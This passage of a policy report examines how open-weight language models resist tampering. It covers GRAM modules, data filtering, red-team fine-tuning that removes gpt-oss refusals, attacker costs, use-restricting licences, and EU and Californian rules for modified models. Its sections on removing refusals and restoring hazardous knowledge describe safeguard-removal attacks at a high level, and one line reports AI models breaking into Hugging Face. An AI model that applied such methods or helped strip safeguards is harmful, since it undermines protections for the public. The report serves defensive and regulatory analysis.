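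Their method is called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). A language model is a stack of layers, and most of the weights in each layer sit in a block that transforms the signal passing through. GRAM keeps a large core block in each layer and adds a small module beside it for every restricted subject. The layer's output is the sum of the parts that are switched on:

output = E₁(input) + m₂E₂(input) + … + m_N E_N(input)

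E₁ is the core block, which is always on. Each of the other Es is a module, and its m is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off.

Labels on the training text determine which parts of the model learn from it. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both process it. The module always learns from the paper, but the core learns from it only some of the time. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the module. A developer can switch the module on for approved users of a closed service, or delete it before publishing the weights.

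In a first trial, the researchers trained small models on children's stories and treated four story topics as restricted. They scored each model against an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 1 means the model predicts text on a topic as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.8 means it predicts it as well as the ordinary model did 80% of the way through training.

| Method | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
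|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering, while fine-tuning almost completely reversed the unlearning. The scores for removed topics are high because all children's stories share a lot of language.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained a model with 800 million weights on general text, code, and small collections on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a less common programming language. GRAM produced five versions of the model in one training run, while filtering needed five runs.

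GRAM did better than filtering when half the training text had no labels. The filtered model scored 0.85 on the removed subjects and the GRAM model scored 0.60, where lower is better. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. This would be an advantage, because nobody can label a huge training set perfectly.

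The experiment also included models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The larger the model, the more both filtering and GRAM reduced its performance on the removed subjects relative to the ordinary model, with little loss on other subjects. This is the best evidence so far that filtering works better in larger models, but Kimi K3 has 560 times as many weights as the largest model tested.

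The test of resistance was also mild. The researchers fine-tuned on about half a million tokens per subject, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect that a larger attack would recover some of the missing ability. They did not test the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which might spread restricted knowledge back into the core.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) addresses that last gap. It applies the same idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised blocks, called experts. The router keeps sending hazardous material to the same experts during later training, so those experts absorb what the model learns from it. The developer then removes them from the public model and keeps the complete model for authorised users. The paper reports that hazardous ability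 does not rebound in the remaining model.

Developers who used either method would have to guard the removed parts as carefully as the weights of a closed model. In GRAM, switching a module back on restores the ability, so anyone with the public model could presumably restore it using a leaked module.

### Testing the worst case before release

Developers can also try to find out what an attacker would gain by modifying a model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made harmful versions of it for *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero without harming its other abilities, and then trained separate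 versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They also tested three open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model beat o3 on one, by one point, and did worse on the other three. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. The extra training in hacking improved results only slightly, within the margin of error. No model could break into the simulated company networks without hints.

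Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models but did not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study is a good example of measuring marginal risk, because it compares the model an attacker could make with what attackers already had. The researchers probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because they did not give the rival open models the same extra training. They may also have understated what a determined attacker could do, because they had limited training data and did not try to restore the biology material that OpenAI had removed. The findings on hacking were out of date within a year, when OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face.

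A test like this must be repeated for each new model, and few developers seem to do that. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that the leading developers of open models rigorously tested them with the safeguards removed. In the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. They also object that OpenAI judged its own results by its own standards, with no outside oversight.

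### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. Much of the biology they removed fits this description. A model can't infer the result of a specialised virology experiment from general text, so it lacks that information when the papers reporting it are removed. Filtering has been much less successful against tendencies such as writing insults, which require no special knowledge.

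Hacking depends more on skill. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read the code, predict what it will do and notice where that differs from what the programmer intended, just as a programmer does when fixing an ordinary bug. A developer could delete every text about hacking from the training data and still have a model that is good at much of it. Deleting the code as well would ruin the model for programming, one of the most valuable uses of AI. Bengio and colleagues give coding as an example of this conflict between safety and usefulness, and Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defence in computer security as an open problem for filtering.

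OpenAI's worst-case study supports this view. The altered model failed at hacking mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon on promising approaches, weaknesses that have little to do with security. If these are the main obstacles, a model will become better at hacking as it becomes a better assistant, whatever the developer removes from the training data.

The cybersecurity results for TAR and GRAM do not contradict this. Tamirisa and colleagues tested models with multiple-choice questions, and Roland and colleagues measured how well a model predicts the text of computer science papers. A model could do badly on both and still find a flaw in a program.

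Filtering can also fail in biology if the developer does too little of it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an existing filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced this way. After the same training to remove refusals, the two did about equally well in biology. One likely reason is that half a collection still gives the model plenty to learn from. Casper and colleagues note that developers publish too little about their filters for outsiders to compare them precisely.

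### What resistance costs an attacker

None of these methods can make tampering impossible, since anyone with a copy of the weights can change them. At worst, an attacker can teach a filtered model the missing material the same way the developer would have. Tamirisa and colleagues excluded attackers willing to spend a large part of a model's original training cost, since such attackers could train their own model without safeguards.

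The value of a defence therefore depends mainly on how much it raises the cost of an attack. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% as much text as the original training (305 million tokens against 550 billion) and took about 17 hours on two chips. At an illustrative rental price of $5 per chip per hour, that would cost $170. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands.

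They expect data to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP questions and accompanying papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, and those are fairly harmless substitutes. Collecting good material on actual weapons might take tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. An attacker with that much expertise needs the model less. So filtering probably works best against novices, whom a capable model would also help most.

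The protection also weakens if one capable group alters the model and shares the result. People have already shared models with their refusals removed, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards. A group that had put a lot of resources into restoring dangerous knowledge might have more reason to keep its model private, but there is little evidence either way.

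Attacks may also become easier over time. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI models can increasingly help with the engineering needed to undo a safeguard. That help would weaken defences that rely on an attacker's lack of technical skill. It would be less useful for supplying missing data, unless another available model already had the missing knowledge and could write the training material.

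Filtering a model's training data, like withholding the model, achieves little if an attacker can download an unfiltered model of similar ability. Some developers still publish capable models with weak safeguards, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

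## Licences that forbid harmful uses

A developer can also publish modifiable weights under a licence that limits what people may lawfully do with them. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed this as a legally enforceable way to promote responsible use. Developers would list forbidden uses in the licence, in what are now called behavioural-use clauses. This is much cheaper than filtering or tamper-resistant training, and it takes no abilities away from users who keep to the terms. But a licence does not technically prevent anyone from breaking its terms, so its value depends on whether people comply and whether anyone can enforce it.

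### What makes a licence binding

Ordinary software licences rely mainly on copyright. The programmer owns the copyright in the code, so others need permission to copy it, which the licence gives on certain conditions. Anyone who copies the code without meeting them infringes the copyright. An American appeals court confirmed in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that this also holds for open-source licences. Copyright applies to everybody, including someone who got the code from a friend and never saw the licence.

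Henderson and Lemley (2024) explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that a copyright suit can enforce only those licence terms that relate directly to the permission to copy. Other terms fall under contract law, which binds only the people who agreed to them. Meta gets that agreement by making people accept its terms before they download a Llama model from the official source.

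Someone who modifies a model could escape either kind of term by publishing the altered version under a new licence. Licences with behavioural-use clauses therefore require anyone who shares the model, or a modified version, to pass the restrictions on. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, compared seven such licences and found this requirement in all of them. This requirement resembles the "copyleft" rule in some software licences, which requires modified versions to keep the original terms.

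### Four licences compared

The MIT licence, a standard licence for open-source software, lets people use, change and sell the work as they like, provided they include the copyright notice and the licence text. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2, the predecessor of Kimi K3, kept this grant of rights and added one paragraph requiring very large businesses to display the model's name (ScanCode LicenseDB, *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*).

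The Kimi K3 licence adds a stricter commercial condition. According to the blog Interconnected, a company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can sell access to the model as a cloud service. Almost every cloud platform that resells models is above that threshold.

Open and Responsible AI Licences (OpenRAIL) take the opposite approach. They allow unlimited use, modification and sharing, except for a list of forbidden uses. Meta's Llama licences contain both kinds of clause.

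| Licence | Clauses that protect the public | Clauses that protect the developer's business |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRAIL | No illegal uses, harmful disinformation, medical advice or predictions that a person will commit a crime | None |
| Llama | No promotion of violence, harassment or unlicensed professional practice; version 3.2 also forbids removing safety measures | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission; since version 3.1, the names of derived models must begin with "Llama" |
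| Kimi K3 | None reported | Large resellers need a separate agreement; products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display "Kimi K3" |
| MIT | None | None, apart from keeping the notice and licence text |

Fine-tuning Kimi K3 to write malicious software may well be a crime, but it breaks none of the conditions in the table. A customised licence therefore does not show that a developer has tried to prevent misuse.

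Llama 3.2's terms come closest to forbidding dangerous modification. They prohibit any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) mentions badLlama, a version of Llama without the original safeguards, which plausibly violates Meta's licence.

Some commercial clauses also restrict modification. Llama 2's licence prohibited using the model or its outputs to improve other language models, a rule Meta dropped with Llama 3.1. Stability AI has a similar rule for one of its image generators. These clauses limit competition and have little to do with safety.

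### How widely developers use them

Behavioural-use clauses spread quickly. In January 2024 McDuff and colleagues counted 174,163 model repositories on Hugging Face with a stated licence. Of these, 41,700 used a RAIL licence, the family that includes OpenRAIL. That was 24%, up from 1% in September 2022. Only Apache, a permissive licence similar to MIT, was more common. Another 3,566 repositories used the Llama 2 licence.

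Much of the growth in the use of RAIL licences came from a few popular models and the models derived from them. The image generator Stable Diffusion had a RAIL licence, so people who published altered versions were supposed to keep the licence's restrictions. RAIL licences ranked only fourth by number of downloads.

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 114,797 models in April 2025 under licences written specifically for machine learning, about two and a half times the combined RAIL and Llama 2 total from January 2024. But the share of licensed models had fallen from 26% to 19%. The comparison is rough because the two studies define their categories differently.

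McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four developers who had chosen such licences. A common theme was the conflict between wanting to share their work and worrying about how people would use it. They found standard software licences a poor fit for AI, but one said the team lacked the expertise and resources to adapt a licence.

### How restrictions get lost

Jewitt and colleagues then checked whether programmers carried the terms over when they built models into applications. They took 9,112 popular models from Hugging Face and searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for Python programs that named them. They counted only programs with working code that loaded a model, not those that only mentioned one in a comment. They compared each model's licence with the application's.

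Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 128,568 (35.5%) had a licence conflict. In 85% of those conflicts, the model had a machine-learning licence and the application had a permissive one, such as MIT. Only 0.4% of the links from models with machine-learning licences led to an application that also had a machine-learning licence.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the definition of a conflict. The rate was 3.2% when Jewitt and colleagues applied a compatibility table from the European Commission, and 1.1% when they used one from an earlier study. They attribute the difference from the Commission's table to the duty to pass on use restrictions, which older tables were not designed to cover. Their own method may overstate the problem, because programmers can put an MIT licence on their own code while the model keeps its original terms, and a program can fetch a model from Hugging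 Face without including a copy. The researchers also did not examine whether anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose. Still, a person who finds one of these applications on GitHub will rarely learn from its licence that the model has restrictions.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a later study of simpler licences, suggests that carelessness explains much of the loss. It examined 4,077 models with MIT, Apache or similar labels. These licences require little more than a copy of the licence text and a copyright notice, but 95.8% of the models lacked the full text. Even where a model had both, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice (121 of 2,104 links). The study counted only exact matches, so it would have missed reworded notices. But if most programmers do not keep a short notice that is easy to keep, they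 are unlikely to pass on a long list of forbidden uses.

The way the sites work may be part of the cause. By convention, GitHub projects include a licence file with the code, and 74% of the applications had both the licence text and a copyright notice. Hugging Face shows the licence as a label on the model's page, and only 3.2% of the models had both. Hosting sites could probably raise these rates by requiring a licence file with each upload.

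### Whether anyone owns the weights

Suppose Ana accepts Meta's terms, downloads a model and publishes an altered copy without the terms. Ben then downloads her copy. If Meta owns a copyright in the weights, it can sue Ben for infringement. If it has only a contract, it can sue Ana but probably not Ben, who never agreed to the terms. Meta's ability to enforce its terms against people like Ben therefore depends largely on whether copyright covers weights.

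Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, think copyright probably does not protect model weights, at least in the United States. American copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine produces without creative human input. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Copyright law also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

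Copyright protects compiled software, which, like model weights, is a long string of numbers that no person typed. Henderson and Lemley argue that compiled software still expresses human choices because a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote. Weights differ because they aren't translated from anything a person wrote.

A developer would have difficulty claiming the weights as a compilation of its training data. American law protects a compilation only if someone selected or arranged the contents creatively, and gathering whatever is available on the internet hardly qualifies. Developers also seldom own the data. They may own the software that runs the model, but users can easily replace it with another program.

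The remaining option is a contract, which would not bind Ben and has other problems. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and American courts disagree about when a contract claim is. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court held that federal law generally does not override a simple contract between two parties. Another ruled in 2022 that the lyrics site Genius could not use its terms of service to stop Google from copying transcriptions of songs whose copyright Genius did not own. A developer that holds no copyright in its weights would be in a similar position.

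Henderson and Lemley expect clauses against harmful uses to do better in court than clauses against competitors, because they concern what people do with a model and not just whether they copy it. But companies have more reason to enforce the clauses that protect their revenue. Developers may also hesitate to sue because many of them trained their models on material from other people's websites, sometimes possibly against those sites' terms, and a ruling that such terms are binding could be used against them.

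As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce a clause against harmful use. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids harassing people, for example, but its developer had not sued the many users who made sexual images of real people with the model. In March 2023, Meta sent takedown requests over unofficial copies of its first Llama model, but it gave up as the copies multiplied and some recipients objected.

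In August 2024, by contrast, the City Attorney of San Francisco sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make such images. He relied on California business law, which applies regardless of what the model's licence allows or who owns the weights. Henderson and Lemley recommend this route. They want legislatures and courts to decide which uses of AI are unlawful, and they warn governments against relying on private terms, as California did when it required developers to include such a term in their licences.

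### Whom the terms still influence

A licence term can affect behaviour even if a court might not enforce it. In *Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm Cooley calls licensing "the threshold issue" for companies considering an open-weight model, and advises them to check for forbidden uses before they deploy one. A company with lawyers and a reputation to protect will usually choose another model rather than risk a lawsuit, even one it might win. Henderson and Lemley accept this, and cite research showing that people feel bound by contracts that the law would not enforce.

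A licence can also give hosting sites grounds to remove a model that breaches it, without waiting for a court, though many sites have their own rules against harmful models. Modifiers can also learn from the licence what the original developer considers unacceptable, which may matter to those who have not thought about it.

But firms that read licences carefully rarely make sexual deepfakes or malicious software. Moonshot's resale clause is more likely to work than a ban on harassment because it applies to cloud companies, which are few, easy to find and able to pay, unlike people who run models at home.

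Licence terms can also deter legitimate researchers without stopping criminals. Llama 3.2's ban on removing safety measures has no exception for good-faith research, so a careful university might avoid testing how easily the safeguards can be removed. Henderson and Lemley report that researchers have already complained about this effect.

### The open-source objection

The Open Source Initiative's objection is more basic, because its definition of open-source software does not allow a licence to discriminate against particular users or fields of use. Nobel and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.2 fails on both counts because of its 700-million-user limit and its list of forbidden uses. By the same reasoning, OpenRAIL fails because of its forbidden uses and Kimi K3 because of its resale clause. Stefano Maffulli had argued on the Initiative's blog that Llama 2's licence was not open source. When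 Kimi K2 came out, he asked on the Initiative's licence-discussion list, in *A new kind of badgeware license?* (Maffulli, 2025), whether the display requirement was a new form of "badgeware", software that users must label with the maker's brand.

The objection is partly about the name, since calling a restricted model "open source" implies that users have rights they do not have. The freedoms also have practical value, because someone who builds on open-source software does not have to ask what the author would think of the project, or worry about needing the author's permission if it succeeds. A ban on medical advice could stop a clinic from using a model that would help its patients, and Henderson and Lemley say blanket bans like this are arguably harmful. Unlike a law, such a ban comes from a company that the people affected cannot vote out.

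McDuff and colleagues sorted the clauses in their seven licences into 22 types, and no two licences had exactly the same set. A programmer who combines several models may therefore have to follow the strictest rules of each, and may be unable to combine them at all with code under certain copyleft licences. McDuff and colleagues propose a shared core of standard clauses, with optional additions for fields such as medicine, and a tool that assembles the licence. That would reduce the confusion, but the licences would still forbid some uses.

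McDuff and colleagues reply that without such licences, developers who cannot afford custom legal agreements often have to choose between releasing a model with no restrictions and not releasing it. On this view, use restrictions make more models available. This benefits users, but its benefit for safety is doubtful if the model is dangerous, because the developer gives up control of the weights and relies on promises it may be unable to enforce.

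## European and Californian law on modified models

Unlike a licence, a law can bind everyone who modifies a model, but lawmakers must decide how to divide the duties between the original developer and the modifier. The developer knows the model best. The modifier controls the change, but may be a hobbyist with no lawyer and no way to test for dangerous abilities. The European Union (EU) and California have divided the duties differently.

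### What the EU asks of open models

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission enforces these rules and explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

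The provider of such a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Uploading the weights to a public site can count, even if the download is free, as long as the provider does so in the course of a commercial activity. Providers must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
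- publish a summary of the training data

Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties and do not need a representative. The reasoning is that publishing a model's weights, along with information about its design and use, already makes it fairly transparent. The copyright policy and the data summary are still required because weights reveal little about the training data.

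The exemption applies only if the licence lets people access, use, modify and share the model. The guidelines rule out licences that limit the number of users or require a separate commercial agreement for some uses. Llama's limit of 700 million monthly users would disqualify it, and Kimi K3's resale clause would probably disqualify that model too. The Commission accepts proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses, which the Open Source Initiative's definition does not allow. But it also describes modification as a right to alter the model without restrictions. A developer that forbids people to remove safeguards, as Meta did with Llama 3.2, might lose the exemption for that reason alone.

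Open models lose the exemption if they pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and hacking. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and so emphasises safeguards before release and clear warnings to users.

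The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when someone who changes a model becomes its provider. The Commission decided that this should happen only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator for such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

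For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is six operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens would therefore take:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is about 1/55,000 of the threshold. To reach it, the modifier would need to train on about 5.6 trillion tokens, which is on the scale of a major model's original training.

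If modifiers cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original training took, the guidelines instead set a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. Modifiers who cross the threshold have to document only their own changes and the data they added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties.

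The rule is practical to apply because computing power is easier to estimate than danger. A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike, since the same fine-tuning takes more computing power on a larger model. The rule spares the many people who adapt models for ordinary purposes. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold, but it expects the rule to matter more as modifiers use more computing power.

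But the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the modification is. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attempt to restore dangerous biological knowledge used roughly 600 times less computing than the threshold, and removing a model's refusals can take far less than that. Conversely, a company that trained a model on trillions of tokens of legal documents in minority languages could become a provider without making the model any more dangerous.

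The amount of computing used is also an unreliable guide to capability. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite a study of techniques for improving finished models, such as teaching them to use a web browser. Most of these techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have. Fine-tuning, where it was involved, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

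The European Commission could in principle still treat removing safeguards as a significant change in systemic risk, even if it takes little compute, because the one-third threshold is only an indicator. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* describes cases where modifiers become providers as exceptional and equates them with crossing that threshold, so a modifier who stays far below it has little reason to expect enforcement.

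The original provider may still have duties regarding modifications that use little compute. The guidelines justify the threshold partly by saying that a provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that it can foresee the effects of some smaller changes, and the removal of refusals is among the most predictable. A provider of an open model with systemic risk should therefore include the removal of refusals in its risk assessment before release. This makes the rule more defensible, but it does not cover models below 10²⁵ operations, whose providers have no duty under these rules to assess such risks.

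Another approach is to classify modifications by type. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Hacker and Holweg proposed treating extensive fine-tuning, training on human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) as substantial modifications, and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial. This would cover changes that the one-third rule misses because they use little compute, though regulators would have to decide what counts as minor fine-tuning.

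The AI Act already uses a test with no computing threshold for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Anyone who substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that retraining counts as substantial only if the original provider had not planned for it when first assessing the system. The provider's duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest and depend on what the system is for, so they would not normally cover a general chatbot without safeguards. A separate EU ban covers tools for making sexual deepfakes.

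### Who pays when a modified product causes harm

The Commission's guidelines do not affect liability, so a modifier far below the one-third threshold may still have to pay for damage. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that enter the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software and AI systems. Injured people must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume some of what they must show when the technical evidence is too complex. The damage can be death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of private property or data.

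Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes liable as a manufacturer. A modification is substantial if product safety rules define it that way. Where those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Modifiers are not liable for defects in parts they did not affect.

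A company that fine-tunes an open model into a counselling app might weaken the model's responses to users who mention suicide. If a user then suffers harm, the company could be liable even if the fine-tuning cost $200 and nobody noticed the change. Unlike the one-third rule, the directive thus gives companies a reason to test their modified models.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who shares a modified model for free is therefore safe from these claims. The volunteer would lose this protection by charging a price, or by asking for personal data in exchange, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security or compatibility. If a company builds the volunteer's model into a commercial product, the company can be liable for the model's defects, but the volunteer is not. This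 puts the cost on the party that earns money from the product and can buy insurance.

It is less clear how the directive applies to a bare file of weights. The directive treats software as a product but not information, and courts have yet to decide whether weights are more like software or information. The directive is also poorly suited to deliberate misuse. An attacker who modifies a model for private use supplies no product, and the victim of a cyberattack would struggle to use the criminal's alteration as evidence that the original model was defective.

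### Two Californian bills on catastrophic risk

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which would have made developers responsible for modified versions of their models. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent these models from causing or materially enabling catastrophic harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. The duty also covered "derivatives", including copies that someone else had fine-tuned.

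SB 1047 also passed responsibility to the modifier above a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and a cost of more than $10 million. The computing figure is 30% of the threshold for the original model, close to the third that the EU later chose. But below its threshold, the bill gave the original developer an explicit duty of care for what others made from the model, and that duty covered cheap removal of safeguards.

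Critics objected that developers cannot be responsible for what strangers do with published weights, and that the bill would discourage open releases. Supporters could reply that the bill required only reasonable care, which does not guarantee safety, and that developers did not have to be able to shut down copies outside their control. Still, if fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, a cautious company might have concluded that it could comply safely only by withholding the weights. The bill was arguably meant to have that effect on models that could help cause mass deaths.

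Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same criticism applies to the EU's thresholds.

Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, returned with a narrower bill, SB 53. His July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, says he based the new version on recommendations from experts whom Newsom had convened. Newsom signed it that September. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the law requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage risks, explain how they assess catastrophic ones, and report certain safety incidents. It also protects employees who report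 dangers. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the law by giving up safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the earlier duty of care for derivatives. A company that describes its approach to risk and publishes the weights can comply with the law even if someone removes the safeguards soon afterwards. The disclosures may still be useful, because outsiders can see whether the company considered that possibility and criticise it if it did not.

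### The rule on revoking licences

California's AI Transparency Act deals with the narrower problem of recognising images, video and audio made by AI. As enacted in 2024, it required providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden marking in such content, with details such as the provider's name, the system's version and the time of creation.

Someone with a copy of the system could disable the marking, so the law also covered licensees. Under the original rule, reproduced in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act*, providers had to require licensees by contract to keep the marking function. If a provider learned that a licensee had disabled it, the provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

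In June 2026 the code-sharing site GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking the legislature to change this rule. They argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design, and that people could not safely build on a developer's work if the developer could withdraw permission. They also considered revocation unnecessary because the law already applied directly to developers who modify and deploy AI systems. They preferred the approach in an EU code of practice on marking AI content, which lets open-source developers meet their responsibility by describing good practice in their documentation.

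The legislature changed the rule through SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026, only about two months after the original rule. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new procedure:

1. The provider tells licensees about their legal duties when granting the licence.
2. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it breaks the law, it has 72 hours either to end the licensee's permission or to send a notice.
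3. A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using and sharing it, and to report back.
4. If the licensee does neither or fails to report, the provider informs California's Attorney General.

Providers have no duty to monitor licensees or investigate them.

A developer that released a model under an irrevocable licence can now comply by sending a notice, which answers the coalition's main objection. Enforcement also no longer depends on the developer's rights in the weights, which copyright law may not recognise, because the state can seek $5,000 per violation from a licensee who ignores the notice.

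But SB 1000 also removed the threshold of a million users (CalMatters, 2026), so the law now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. A blog post about the August draft, *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, points out that this could include a person who publishes a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion. Such a person must embed the marking and offer a free tool for checking it, though a link to someone else's suitable tool is enough. This direct duty probably matters more to modifiers than the revised licence rule, and unlike the EU's rule, it has no computing threshold.

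The same post identifies a difficulty that remains in the final law. The marking must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", yet anyone with the weights can take out the step that adds it. Providers must include markings only as far as this is technically feasible, but the law does not settle whether that qualification excuses open models. If it does, the requirement has little effect on them, and if it does not, publishing an open image model in California may be unlawful.

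From 1 January 2027, websites that offer models for download must also not knowingly provide systems that fail to add the markings. Because the law now covers small developers, this could affect a huge number of models. The blog post predicts that cautious sites, unable to assess each model, will use filters or geographical blocks, or ask uploaders to certify compliance.

### Should duties follow knowledge and control?

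In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) derives from recent Californian laws the general principle that duties should reflect what a person knows and controls. One of his examples is a law that requires makers of operating systems to record users' ages. Many volunteer projects have no user accounts, so lawmakers exempted people who distribute systems under licences that let others copy, change and share them. SB 1000 similarly requires providers to notify only the licensees they can identify.

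The principle works well for duties after release, when a developer usually cannot tell who is using a model, but badly for the release itself. A developer has complete control of a model until it voluntarily publishes the weights. If duties depended only on present control, a developer could escape them by publishing a dangerous model. Lawmakers should therefore consider what the developer knew and controlled when it decided to publish.

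Williams and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They want laws to require original developers, before releasing a model, to consider how others might modify it and to add safeguards where feasible. OpenAI made such an assessment when it tried to create dangerous versions of gpt-oss. Other measures they discuss, such as monitoring modifications and checking customers' identities, are impractical once the weights are public.

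They are more cautious about imposing duties on people who modify models. Hugging Face already hosted more than 900,000 models when they wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Rules for everyone who modifies a model would be hard to enforce and would burden small firms most. They also found surprisingly few verified cases of a modified model causing concrete harm, perhaps because it is difficult to prove that the modification was responsible. They recommend voluntary guidance first, and binding duties only if harms continue despite rules for original developers.

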